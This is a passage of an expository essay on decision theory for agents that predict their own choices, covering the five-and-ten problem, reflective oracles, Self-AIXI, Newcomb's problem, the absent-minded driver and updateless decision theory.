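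The betting argument might rule out this exception. If the distractible agent could win 100 by opening the box tomorrow, it would probably remember to open it, so the offer would change the probability it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz suggests imagining that the agent forgets the bet as soon as it accepts, so that the bet can't affect what it does tomorrow. This doesn't help with an act the agent chooses at the same time as the bet, because there is no time to forget.

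Suppose the agent thinks it has a 0.4 chance of opening the box if it buys the key, and no chance otherwise. If it also thought it had a 0.1 chance of opening the box today, its probability of buying the key would have to be 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Rabinowicz notes that the strong thesis must therefore rule out the 0.1 as well as the 0.25. But it allows the 0.4, which is conditional on buying the key and is the only one of these probabilities that the formula uses.

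Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, gives the agent probabilities for events in the world conditional on each course of action, but none for the courses themselves. He also says that choosing a whole course at the start would be naive, because only the first act has to be chosen immediately and the agent may be better informed when it chooses the next. His formula therefore includes probabilities for the *decision situations* the agent may be in later, each defined by its beliefs and desires at that time. Someone who prefers to avoid probabilities for acts could use this idea for the distractible agent. The agent would predict a 0.2 chance of still having the box in mind at step 2 and work out separately what it would do in that state, and the key would still be worth 1.

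Predicting one's later choices can be a way of avoiding responsibility for them. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and says that he will gamble it away, and that anyone who knows him would expect the same. He agrees that there are better uses for the money. He seems wrong to treat his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is up to him. Hieronymi describes a better use of such predictions. Someone considering whistle-blowing may need to know that their resolve will hold, and their confidence that it will can be part of their reason to begin, even though the later choices are still theirs to make.

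### The five-and-ten problem

A computer program might be able to predict itself far better than people can predict themselves, because it could read its own code and work out what the code will do. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), from a series of essays on agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses a case in which this knowledge does harm.

An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If the program finds one, the agent takes the 5. Otherwise, the agent takes the 10. This seems safe, since taking the 10 yields 10.

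Now let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent can reason about S like this:

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the program to find.
2. The program will find it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the 5.
3. The agent will get 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent won't take the 10. In logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true too.
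5. Therefore, if S has such a proof, S is true.

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. Steps 1 to 5 of the agent's reasoning prove that conditional statement, so S is provable. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

What the agent proved is true. Because it takes the 5, "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true in the logician's sense, and so is "if I take the 10, I get a million." But the agent needed to know what *would* happen if it took the 10, and the logician's "if" doesn't express that. A similar proof could make an agent pass up the key, because "if I buy the key, I will leave the box shut" is true of any agent that doesn't buy the key. The pessimist, by contrast, had a false belief about what it would do with a key, and buying one once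 would have given it evidence against that belief.

Demski observes that people can also have absurd ideas about acts they know they won't perform. Someone who is sure they will take the 10 might conclude that they would have to be blind to take the 5. This does no harm, because they take the 10 anyway. By contrast, the agent that takes the 5 has an absurd idea about the better option.

An agent that uses probabilities has the same problem. If it is certain that it will take the 5, its probabilities given that it takes the 10 are undefined, and the rules of probability don't require it to choose sensible values for them.

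### Acting against the proof, or at random

One proposed solution is the *chicken rule*: if the agent proves that it will take one action, it takes another. From S and the fact that taking the 10 yields 10, the agent could deduce that it won't take the 10. The rule would then make it take the 10. So S can't be provable unless the agent's proof system is unreliable, and the agent avoids Löb's trap. Garrabrant says that an agent following this rule will, with enough time, prove the correct values for both bills. But he warns that the rule was designed for provers that derive every consequence of what they prove. Other provers might prove "I take the 5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the 5", and so fall into the trap.

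Another solution is for the agent to act at random occasionally. If it takes a random bill one time in a hundred, it sometimes takes the 10 and gets 10, so a reliable proof system can't prove that it would get 0. The probability of taking the 10 is then above zero, so P(o|a) is defined. Garrabrant stresses that the agent must actually explore. Being unsure what it will do isn't enough, because an agent that never takes the 10 has no good reason to stay unsure.

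Exploring lowers the agent's average total even in the key-and-box example. Suppose that at each step the agent picks a random action with probability 0.1 and otherwise makes the best choice. It opens the box with probability 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92, so the key is worth 8.2 instead of 9. It also sometimes takes the coin by accident at step 1, which reduces its average total to 7.89. More seriously, it may randomly do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

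Exploration can also mislead, because an action can have different results as a rare experiment than as a habit. In Garrabrant's example, an agent and a predictor each show heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. The predictor knows how likely the agent is to show heads, but not which side it will show. The predictor shows heads if that probability is below a half, and tails otherwise. An agent that shows heads only when it explores, one time in a hundred, wins every time it shows heads and loses every time it shows tails. It concludes that heads is better and switches to it, so the predictor switches to tails. The agent still wins only about one game in a hundred, although it could win half of them by tossing a fair coin.

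### Reflective oracles

*Reflective oracles*, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, address a contradiction that arises when programs predict themselves. Suppose an agent's program asks whether it is more likely than not to take the coin, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is yes, it buys the key, and if the answer is no, it takes the coin, so either answer is wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a similar general claim, that even full information about a free agent that doesn't choose at random may not always be enough to predict what it will do.

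In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't calculate. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines reflective oracles for programs with any number of possible outputs. Each question is whether a given program, on a given input, will produce a particular output with a probability greater than some number p. For a program that always finishes, the oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

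| Oracle's answer to "is the coin more likely than not?" | Probability that the program takes the coin | Is this allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0 | No, since 0 is below a half |
| Always no | 1 | No, since 1 is above a half |
| Yes half the time | 0.5 | Yes, since at exactly a half the oracle may answer at random |

Only the random answer is consistent, so the program can predict itself correctly, but only by predicting that the two actions are equally likely. If a program might run forever without giving an answer, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs, so that their probabilities always add up to 1.

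An ordinary computer can approximate some reflective oracles. Its guesses eventually settle on the right answers, but in general nobody can tell when they have. So reflective oracles are mainly useful for showing that a set of beliefs an agent might hold about itself is consistent. They don't determine what would happen if the agent took an action it never takes, which was the difficulty with the 10-dollar bill.

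### Self-AIXI: one maximum, then predictions

Self-AIXI avoids part of that difficulty by keeping two models. Its model of the environment takes actions as inputs, as AIXI's does, so it can estimate what would follow any action, including one the agent rarely takes. The other model is its mixture of hypotheses about its own policy, which Catt and colleagues write as ζ. The agent differs from AIXI in how it treats its actions after the next one:

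```
AIXI:       max over a1,  average over e1,  max over a2,      average over e2, ...
Self-AIXI:  max over a1,  average over e1,  average over a2,  average over e2, ...
```

Self-AIXI weights the average over a₂ by ζ, so it uses the one-step formula with probabilities from a world-model that includes a self-prediction. Catt and colleagues explain why an agent that plans only one action ahead needn't choose much worse than AIXI. Each good choice improves the agent's record, so its next choice is based on better estimates. In a longer version of the game, where the agent must first travel to the shop that sells the key, it would learn that it opens boxes, then that it buys keys, and only then that the trip is worthwhile.

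The proof that Self-AIXI comes to match AIXI follows the same idea. If the agent has the key and expects to open the box with probability 0.9, its self-model predicts an average payoff of 9. The best action is worth 10, so the gap is 1. As the self-model learns that the agent always opens the box, the gap shrinks to zero. Catt and colleagues then show that, under certain assumptions, if the gap is small at every step, the agent's total shortfall compared with AIXI is also small.

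Self-AIXI's hypotheses must include its true environment and its own policy. It must also be "sensible off-policy", the condition that excluded the pessimist. The proof uses a number α to limit how much larger the agent's expected shortfall can be after the worst action than after the actions it takes. If the one-step gap is below β, the total shortfall is below β/(1 − γ(1 + α)). With β at 0.01, γ at 0.9 and α at 0.05, this limit is about 0.18, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. If α were 0.12, γ(1 + α) would exceed 1 and the proof would give no limit.

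Including the agent's own policy among the hypotheses is hard because the policy depends on the list of hypotheses. Adding a policy to the list may change what the agent does, so that its actual policy is no longer the one on the list. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Catt and colleagues assumed a solution without constructing one, and construct one themselves using reflective oracles. The policies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle include a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes chooses at random.

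Wyeth and colleagues also correct an equation in the original paper, which leaves out what the agent learns about itself from the action it is considering. Taken literally, the equation would make Self-AIXI evaluate its next action causally. In the earlier example with tidy and scatterbrained agents, it would value the key at 1.25 instead of 2.3. Wyeth and colleagues doubt that Catt and colleagues intended this. They do not change the off-policy condition, but they note that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

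Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove that condition by making Self-AIXI explore. Their version picks a random action with a small fixed probability and otherwise acts as Self-AIXI would. They prove that its shortfall from the best policy for its true environment eventually falls below a limit that depends on how often it explores. Its hypotheses must still include the truth about itself and its environment.

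Exploring would also lead the pessimist to start buying keys. If it acted at random one time in a hundred, it would buy a key by accident about once every 200 days. It would open the box almost every time, and after three purchases, or about 600 days, it would have enough evidence to justify buying keys on purpose. A softmax rule, which *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* sometimes uses in place of the maximum, has a similar effect because it gives every action some probability, and gives better actions a higher one.

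The guarantee still holds for an agent that has permanently disabled itself. Suppose one of five moves would disable the agent, and it acts at random one time in a thousand. It will make that move after about 5,000 steps on average, and is certain to make it eventually. Kim and Lee's standard compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current situation, so a disabled agent doesn't fall short. Catt and colleagues had avoided stronger standards of this kind because AIXI doesn't meet them and agents that do are certain to die.

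Maximising only over the next action is therefore enough in the long run if the agent's hypotheses include the truth about its environment and itself, and if it either keeps trying every action or satisfies the off-policy condition. Before then, the agent can apply the one-step formula correctly and still misjudge the value of the key.

### Doing without a separate self-model

Kim and Lee also describe AIQI, an agent with no world-model or self-model. Like Hibbard's self-modelling agent, it predicts the total reward that will follow each action from the rewards that followed its past actions, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI comes close to the best possible policy. For it to get within 0.1 of the best value when γ is 0.9, their theorem requires it to act at random no more than one time in a thousand and to count at least the next 66 rewards.

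The drawback is that AIQI can't separate facts about the world from facts about whoever produced its data. If it learned from the distractible agent's records, it would value the key at 1 and choose the coin, even if it would itself open the box every time. Self-AIXI could keep what it learned about the lock and change its predictions about the agent holding the key.

Meulemans and colleagues instead combine the two models. Their agents consider hypotheses about whole *universes*, and each hypothesis describes how both the agent and its surroundings behave. They note that today's language-model agents similarly use a single network to predict both actions and observations. In the most general version, the agent considers every universe that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to ensure that the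 true universe, including the agent itself, is among the possibilities. Such agents can then predict one another consistently, even when each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to predict about it.

Joint hypotheses also connect the agent's beliefs about itself with its beliefs about everything else. A program that uses one decision procedure for two agents is usually shorter than one that uses two, so universes containing similar agents receive more weight. When an agent with joint hypotheses observes its own choice, it therefore also learns something about how similar agents will choose.

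## When do choosing a policy and choosing step by step disagree?

An agent can plan one action and later choose another even if its goals never change. This can happen when someone predicts what the agent will do and sets up the situation based on that prediction, or when the agent cannot tell whether it has already faced the same choice. In either case, backward induction and choosing a whole policy may disagree.

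### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). A very reliable predictor has already predicted this choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

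Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential decision theorist treats one-boxing as evidence that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000. A causal decision theorist gives the million the same probability either way, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. Two-boxing is therefore worth 1,000 more whatever that probability is. If it is a half, for example, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000.

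The evidential calculation favours one-boxing even with a less accurate predictor, as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore think such problems are common, since employers predict whether employees will be trustworthy, and someone predicting a program may be able to read its code. They cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

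Suppose the agent chooses a policy before the predictor makes the forecast, and the predictor bases the forecast on that policy. The policy then helps to cause what goes into the box, so even a causal decision theorist values a policy of one-boxing at 990,000 and a policy of two-boxing at 11,000. Once the boxes are on the table, the same agent prefers to take both, despite wanting money just as much and having learned nothing surprising. The two methods disagree here because the contents of the box depend on the policy, and the proof that they agree assumes no such dependence.

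### Three sequential theories

Everitt and colleagues extend both decision theories to agents that act more than once. Their agent doesn't know the hidden state of the world, which in Newcomb's problem is whether the opaque box is full. If the agent follows a policy π, they can value an action *a* after a history h in three ways:

```
action-evidential:  V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a)           × [ u(e) + V(h, a, e) ]
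policy-evidential:  V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a, π_later)  × [ u(e) + V(h, a, e) ]
causal:             V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, do(a))       × [ u(e) + V(h, a, e) ]
```

Here u(e) is the utility of the next observation, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π, computed by the same formula. π_later is everything the policy prescribes after the present action. The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the action from outside, so it carries no information about what would normally have led to it. Under each theory, the agent adopts a policy whose action at every decision point has the highest value.

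The two evidential theories differ in how much the agent treats as evidence. Suppose an agent has an even chance of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Illness has a utility of −10, and a doctor can remove the parasite for a fee of 4. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it may meet a kitten, which both kinds of agent would decline to pet because petting it would be a sign of infection. Everitt and colleagues calculate that the action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent already counts its plan not to pet the kitten as a sign of good health, which raises the value of staying away to about −3.5, so it doesn't see the doctor.

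A causal theorist could also try to set the whole policy from outside instead of only the next action. But setting the later actions tells the agent nothing about the hidden state, and those actions can affect only what comes after them. To get the probability of the next observation, we add up the probabilities of everything that could follow it. These sum to 1 whatever the later actions are, so the later actions drop out, leaving

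P(e|h, do(a)) = Σₛ P(s|h) × P(e|s, h, a)

where s is the hidden state. Causal theory therefore has only one sequential form.

### Signing a contract first

In one of their examples, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that requires it to pay a further $2,000 if it two-boxes. Two-boxing normally brings in $1,000 more than one-boxing, but after the agent signs, two-boxing brings in $1,000 less. The predictor therefore expects the agent to one-box and fills the opaque box.

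| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, then one-box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, then two-box | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Don't sign, then one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't sign, then two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Both evidential agents refuse the contract because they will one-box anyway. The causal agent signs, one-boxes and ends with $700,000. It would have had no reason to sign after the prediction, when the contract could no longer affect what was in the box. It pays the $300,000 because it can't rely on itself to one-box. A resolute agent that could stick to the one-boxing policy without a contract would keep this money.

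The causal agent would sign for any fee below $499,000, because the table gives it an even chance of finding the million if it refuses. But if the agent is sure that it would two-box without a contract, it should value refusing at $11,000 instead of $501,000, and be willing to pay up to $989,000 to sign. At a fee of $600,000, an agent that ignored this prediction about itself would refuse and probably get $1,000.

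### Looking into the box first

In another of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, at no cost.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box whatever is there | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then two-box whatever is there | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, then one-box only if the box is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
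| Look, then one-box only if the box is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Don't look, then one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, then two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

By the policy-evidential formula, "look, then one-box whatever is there" ties for the highest value at the start. But the agent won't carry it out. Once it has seen what the box holds, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes. Two-boxing yields 1,001,000 rather than 1,000,000 if the agent sees the million, and 1,000 rather than nothing if it sees an empty box.

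An evidential agent that chooses step by step foresees this and doesn't look. It would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box shut under the action-evidential formula, and up to $979,000 under the policy-evidential one. Looking is harmful here because the predictor rewards a policy that the agent would abandon on seeing the result. Free information is usually harmless to an agent that uses it well. For example, learning whether the key had broken raised the agent's expected total from 7 to 7.6. The causal agent doesn't mind looking, since it two-boxes whether it looks or not.

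Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. They conclude that neither causal nor evidential theory is the final answer, because causal agents do badly in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents do badly in the kitten example, where they give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Causal theorists can reply that two-boxers end up poorer because they faced an empty box and so had worse opportunities. Wells develops this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* and describes a different problem in which, he argues, comparing winnings does count against evidential theory.

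### A best plan with the wrong first move

In both of these examples, the agent had trouble with the last move, but Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* gives a case where the trouble is with the first move. An agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a transparent box containing $7. The right door leads to two opaque boxes, one black and one white, and the agent may take only one of them. A psychologist has worked out which box the agent would take if it went right, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. The agent expects to go left and has no idea which box it would have taken.

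| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go left and take the transparent box | 7 |
| Go right and take the black box | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Go right and take the white box | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Go right | About 10 |

Going left is the best complete plan. But if the agent went right, it would pick one of the boxes, and the psychologist has almost certainly put the $10 in that box. So going left is the worse first move, even for an agent that is sure it will follow the plan.

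The last row is consistent with the rule for expanding over second actions. If we treat "takes the black box" as a prediction of what the agent does when left to itself, the black box almost certainly holds $10 whenever the agent takes it. The same is true of the white box, so the average is about 10. The plan "go right and take the black box" instead fixes the second move in advance, and a causal theorist doesn't treat a move fixed this way as evidence about the psychologist's prediction. An evidential theorist would value both right-hand plans at about 10, and the conflict would disappear.

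The discussion of the case suggests that causal theorists could avoid the conclusion that going left is best by allowing unspecific plans, such as going right without deciding which box to take. That plan is worth about 10, so going left is no longer best. But to assign a value to an unspecific plan, the agent has to predict what it will do at the step left open, and choosing a complete policy was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

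In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) argues that maximising expected utility isn't enough when making a choice changes the expected utilities of the options. In one of his examples, a demon predicts whether the agent will choose A or B. If it predicts A, then A pays 1 and B pays nothing. If it predicts B, then B pays 2 and A pays nothing. An agent who chooses A will take this as evidence that the demon predicted A, and so will still think A is best. The same is true of B. Either choice therefore maximises expected utility once it has been made, although B is clearly better. Weirich adds a rule under which the agent first removes options that others defeat, in a sense he defines, and then picks the remaining option with the best overall result.

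### The absent-minded driver

Poor memory can also make two choices depend on each other, even without a predictor, as LessWrong's entry on the *absent minded driver dilemma* points out.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the example of a man in a bar planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit, X, leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second, Y, leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

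```
[X] ─┬─ exit ──────────────────────────────  0
     │
     └─ continue ── [Y] ─┬─ exit ──────────  4
                         │
                         └─ continue ──────  1
```

An *information set* is a set of decision points that the agent can't tell apart. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines *perfect recall* as the condition that any two decision points in the same information set follow the same sequence of the agent's own information sets and actions. The driver doesn't have perfect recall, because he makes a choice before reaching Y but not before reaching X. He is also *absentminded*, because he can pass through the same information set twice on one journey.

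A policy must prescribe the same behaviour at X and Y, so he can't plan to continue at X and exit at Y. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. Let p be the probability that he continues at each junction, with a fresh random draw each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

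4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, so the best p is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction would give 1.25.

Agents with perfect recall never need to randomise in this way. Piccione and Rubinstein show that forgetful agents can gain from it only if they are absentminded. If an agent reaches an information set at most once, its expected utility is linear in each probability it chooses there, so some single action is always at least as good as a mixture. The driver's formula contains p² because he uses the same p twice. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in which a company puts a recommendation program on many people's phones, and the copies can't communicate for a day. If they all make the same recommendation,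 the company learns little, so each copy should choose at random.

### Second thoughts at the junction

The driver has now set off and sees an exit. Suppose first that he can't randomise, so his plan was to continue at every exit. This plan takes him past both exits, so he gives each a probability of a half of being the one he sees. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from continuing. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he would already have exited at X, so this must be X and he should continue, which makes his reasoning circular.

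Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. Imagine nine typical trips with p at 2/3. Three end in the dangerous area, two at home and four at the motel. The driver sees X on all nine trips and Y on six, so of the 15 junctions he sees, nine are X, and he should be 60% confident that he is at X. Suppose he now reconsiders p, assuming that the new p will apply here and at any junction still to come. Its value is

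0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

The maximum is 1.8, at p = 1/3, while keeping p = 2/3 is worth 1.6. He planned to exit one time in three, but now he would rather exit two times in three. If he made this change at every junction, his trips would be worth only 1 on average instead of 4/3.

The driver's 60% confidence that he is at X also came from the old plan. If p is 1/3, he should be 75% confident that he is at X, and he would then prefer a p of 1/2. His belief and his choice are consistent only when p is 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein identify as his only time-consistent strategy. Its expected payoff, calculated from the bar, is about 1.19.

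In comments on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a 2009 LessWrong post by Wei Dai, one reader lets the belief change along with p. The expected payoff at a junction becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. The reader then explains that the driver shouldn't maximise this quantity because it counts a trip twice if he sees both junctions, although he gets only one payoff. On the nine trips, the payoffs total 12, or 4/3 per trip. If we count the payoff once for each junction seen, the total is 24, and dividing by the 15 junctions seen gives 1.6.

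Counting each junction is right for a bet that the driver can make at every junction. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, gives an example. A $30 lottery ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits, and the chance of continuing at each exit is a half. A forgetful passenger who buys one ticket at the start loses $5 on average, since 0.25 × 100 − 30 = −5. But a passenger who buys one at every junction loses $5 on average at X and gains $20 on average at Y, which they reach half the time. Their average gain is −5 + 0.5 × 20 = $5. The driver can therefore be right to bet using his 60% belief, even though the 1.8 does not justify changing his plan.

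### What can the driver change?

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, sort the replies to their example by whether the driver makes a plan in advance and by what he can control when he reaches a junction. The figure of 1.8 came from assuming that he could change his behaviour at both this junction and the next.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox, because the driver can choose only what he does where he is. He should treat his behaviour at the other junction as given. If he would continue there with probability 2/3, the values are

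| Action now | If this is X (0.6) | If this is Y (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The actions tie, so he has no reason to change his plan. Aumann and colleagues call a choice that passes this test *action-optimal*, and the choice that is best when planning at the bar *planning-optimal*. If the agent can randomise, every planning-optimal choice is also action-optimal. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) uses a similar result to find how two people will bargain when one forgets how many rounds have passed, without working out what that person believes about the date.

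An action-optimal choice isn't always planning-optimal, however. Suppose that the key-and-box agent forgets at step 2 whether it bought the key, and that reading the newspaper is worth 3. Under the policy "take the coin, then read", it gets 5. If it bought the key but still read, it would get 2. If it took the coin but tried the lid, it would expect to get nothing from step 2, because it would expect to have no key. Neither change helps by itself, but buying the key and trying the lid would yield 9. The one-shot deviation principle doesn't rule out the agent's policy, because the agent has only one information set at step 2, where it infers from its policy that it has no key.

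Piccione and Rubinstein also question why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event, when he will be in exactly the same situation at the next exit. Causal and evidential theorists disagree on this too. Suppose the driver's policy is always to exit, so he must be at X. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that a causal theorist expects him to continue once and then exit at Y as usual, which is worth 4. An evidential theorist expects that if he continues now he will also continue at Y, which is worth 1. The causal theorist's 4 is a poor guide to changing the policy, because no policy the driver can follow produces it. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes a case where causal agents make the best choice each time they wake but get a worse result overall, even though nobody disputes what they should believe.

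Itzhak Gilboa treats the driver as two agents who care about the same outcome, with chance deciding which one acts first. Their only symmetric equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. But they could instead settle on one always exiting and the other always continuing, which is worth 2 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the original driver can't do this, because he can't tell which of the two agents he is.

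Joseph Halpern suggests that the driver should reconsider only at the first junction, where his decision is the same as it was in the bar. The weakness of this suggestion is that the driver can't tell whether he is at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein add that if he can infer from his wish to change the plan that he is at X, he should also be able to infer something from his willingness to keep it. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass have players choose and commit to their strategies before the game starts, which removes the temptation to change plans.

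Another reply concerns the 60%. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, someone is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with her memory of the first waking erased before the second. When she wakes, *halfers* give heads a probability of 1/2 and *thirders* give it 1/3. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the driver's paradox depends on thirder beliefs. The driver always knew that he would see an exit, so when he sees one, a halfer can keep the original probabilities of the three destinations. The plan is then still worth 4/3, provided he values the whole trip by those probabilities. But Piccione and Rubinstein find that if he uses a halfer's chance of being at X in the formula for reconsidering p, he still wants to change his plan.

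Tewolde and colleagues show that either belief can support the best plan if the agent combines it with a suitable decision theory. Causal theory works with a general form of thirding, and evidential theory with a general form of halving. Either way, an agent following the best advance policy has no reason to depart from it. With perfect recall, a computer can find that policy in a reasonable time even for large decision trees. Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that the task amounts to finding the highest point of a polynomial, such as 4p − 3p² in a simple case.

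Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view about how to resolve the paradox, but they think the driver should obviously commit to the plan that was best in the bar. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz also accepts that the driver's valuation changes on the road, but denies that this gives the driver a real reason to abandon his plan.

### Choosing the policy once

Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't, at every junction, work out again which plan was best from the bar and follow it. This is the idea behind *updateless decision theory*, which he proposed in the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent finds the complete policy π* with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities it had before observing anything. When it observes a history h, it does what π* prescribes for h, without updating those probabilities. Unlike a resolute agent,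 which keeps to a plan it has already made, an updateless agent can act on a policy it is working out for the first time.

The agent counts every effect of the policy, including effects on predictors and other copies of its program. For the driver, Dai writes a short program that represents the world and calls the agent's program at both junctions. The average payoff is highest if the agent's program returns "exit" for a third of its possible random inputs, so it does that. The calculation doesn't use the probability of being at X. Dai admits that this makes the theory less satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

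Updateless agents can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The policy with the best average score sets the probability of red to the share of remaining balls that are red, as an agent using Bayes' rule would. The two kinds of agent choose differently when what happens in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another.

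The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask for the $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $10,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, the results are:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
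| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An updateless agent pays the $100. The predictor needn't be perfect, since paying is the better policy if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. But the agent is asked for the money only after the coin has landed heads, so it pays knowing that it can no longer get the $10,000.

An agent that chooses a policy would act in much the same way after looking into Newcomb's opaque box. If its policy was to look and then one-box whatever it saw, and the predictor had made one of its rare mistakes, the agent would leave the visible $1,000 and take a box it saw was empty. Critics can say that a decision rule should help an agent in the situation it is actually in, and that the policy's average over other situations is no use to it there. A defender can answer that agents with such policies do better on average, and that an agent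 choosing its own program beforehand would want one.

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), another LessWrong post, tries to make paying seem less strange. It suggests that all the outcomes of a random event really occur, in parallel universes, and that nothing important distinguishes the agent from an identical program running elsewhere. On that view, the $100 buys $10,000 for someone the agent has as much reason to care about as itself. Someone who thinks the coin had only one result, or who cares more about their own universe, has less reason to pay.

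The post's author also argues that an updateless agent, unlike an evidential one, should smoke in cases like the one where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The theory assumes that the agent can freely choose its whole policy, so the author ignores the supposed link between the gene and the choice. One reader thought this reframing "seems like cheating". It is hard to say when a link between the agent's policy and the rest of the world belongs in P(o|π), the probability of an outcome given the policy. Dai also left part of this open. His agent uses a "mathematical intuition" to judge what would follow if its program gave a different answer, but he didn't specify how that intuition should work.

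## What if the second action can always be put off?

An updateless agent carries out the best complete policy, and backward induction finds the best policy by starting from the last step. If a problem has no last step, there may be no best policy.

Suppose an agent can press a button once, at any step. Pressing it at step n yields a utility of 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it yields 0.

| Press at step | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Never |
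|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 |

Pressing at step n + 1 instead of step n adds 1/n − 1/(n + 1) to the payoff. This gain shrinks as n grows but is always positive, so for every plan that includes a press, pressing one step later is better. Never pressing is no better than any of these plans.

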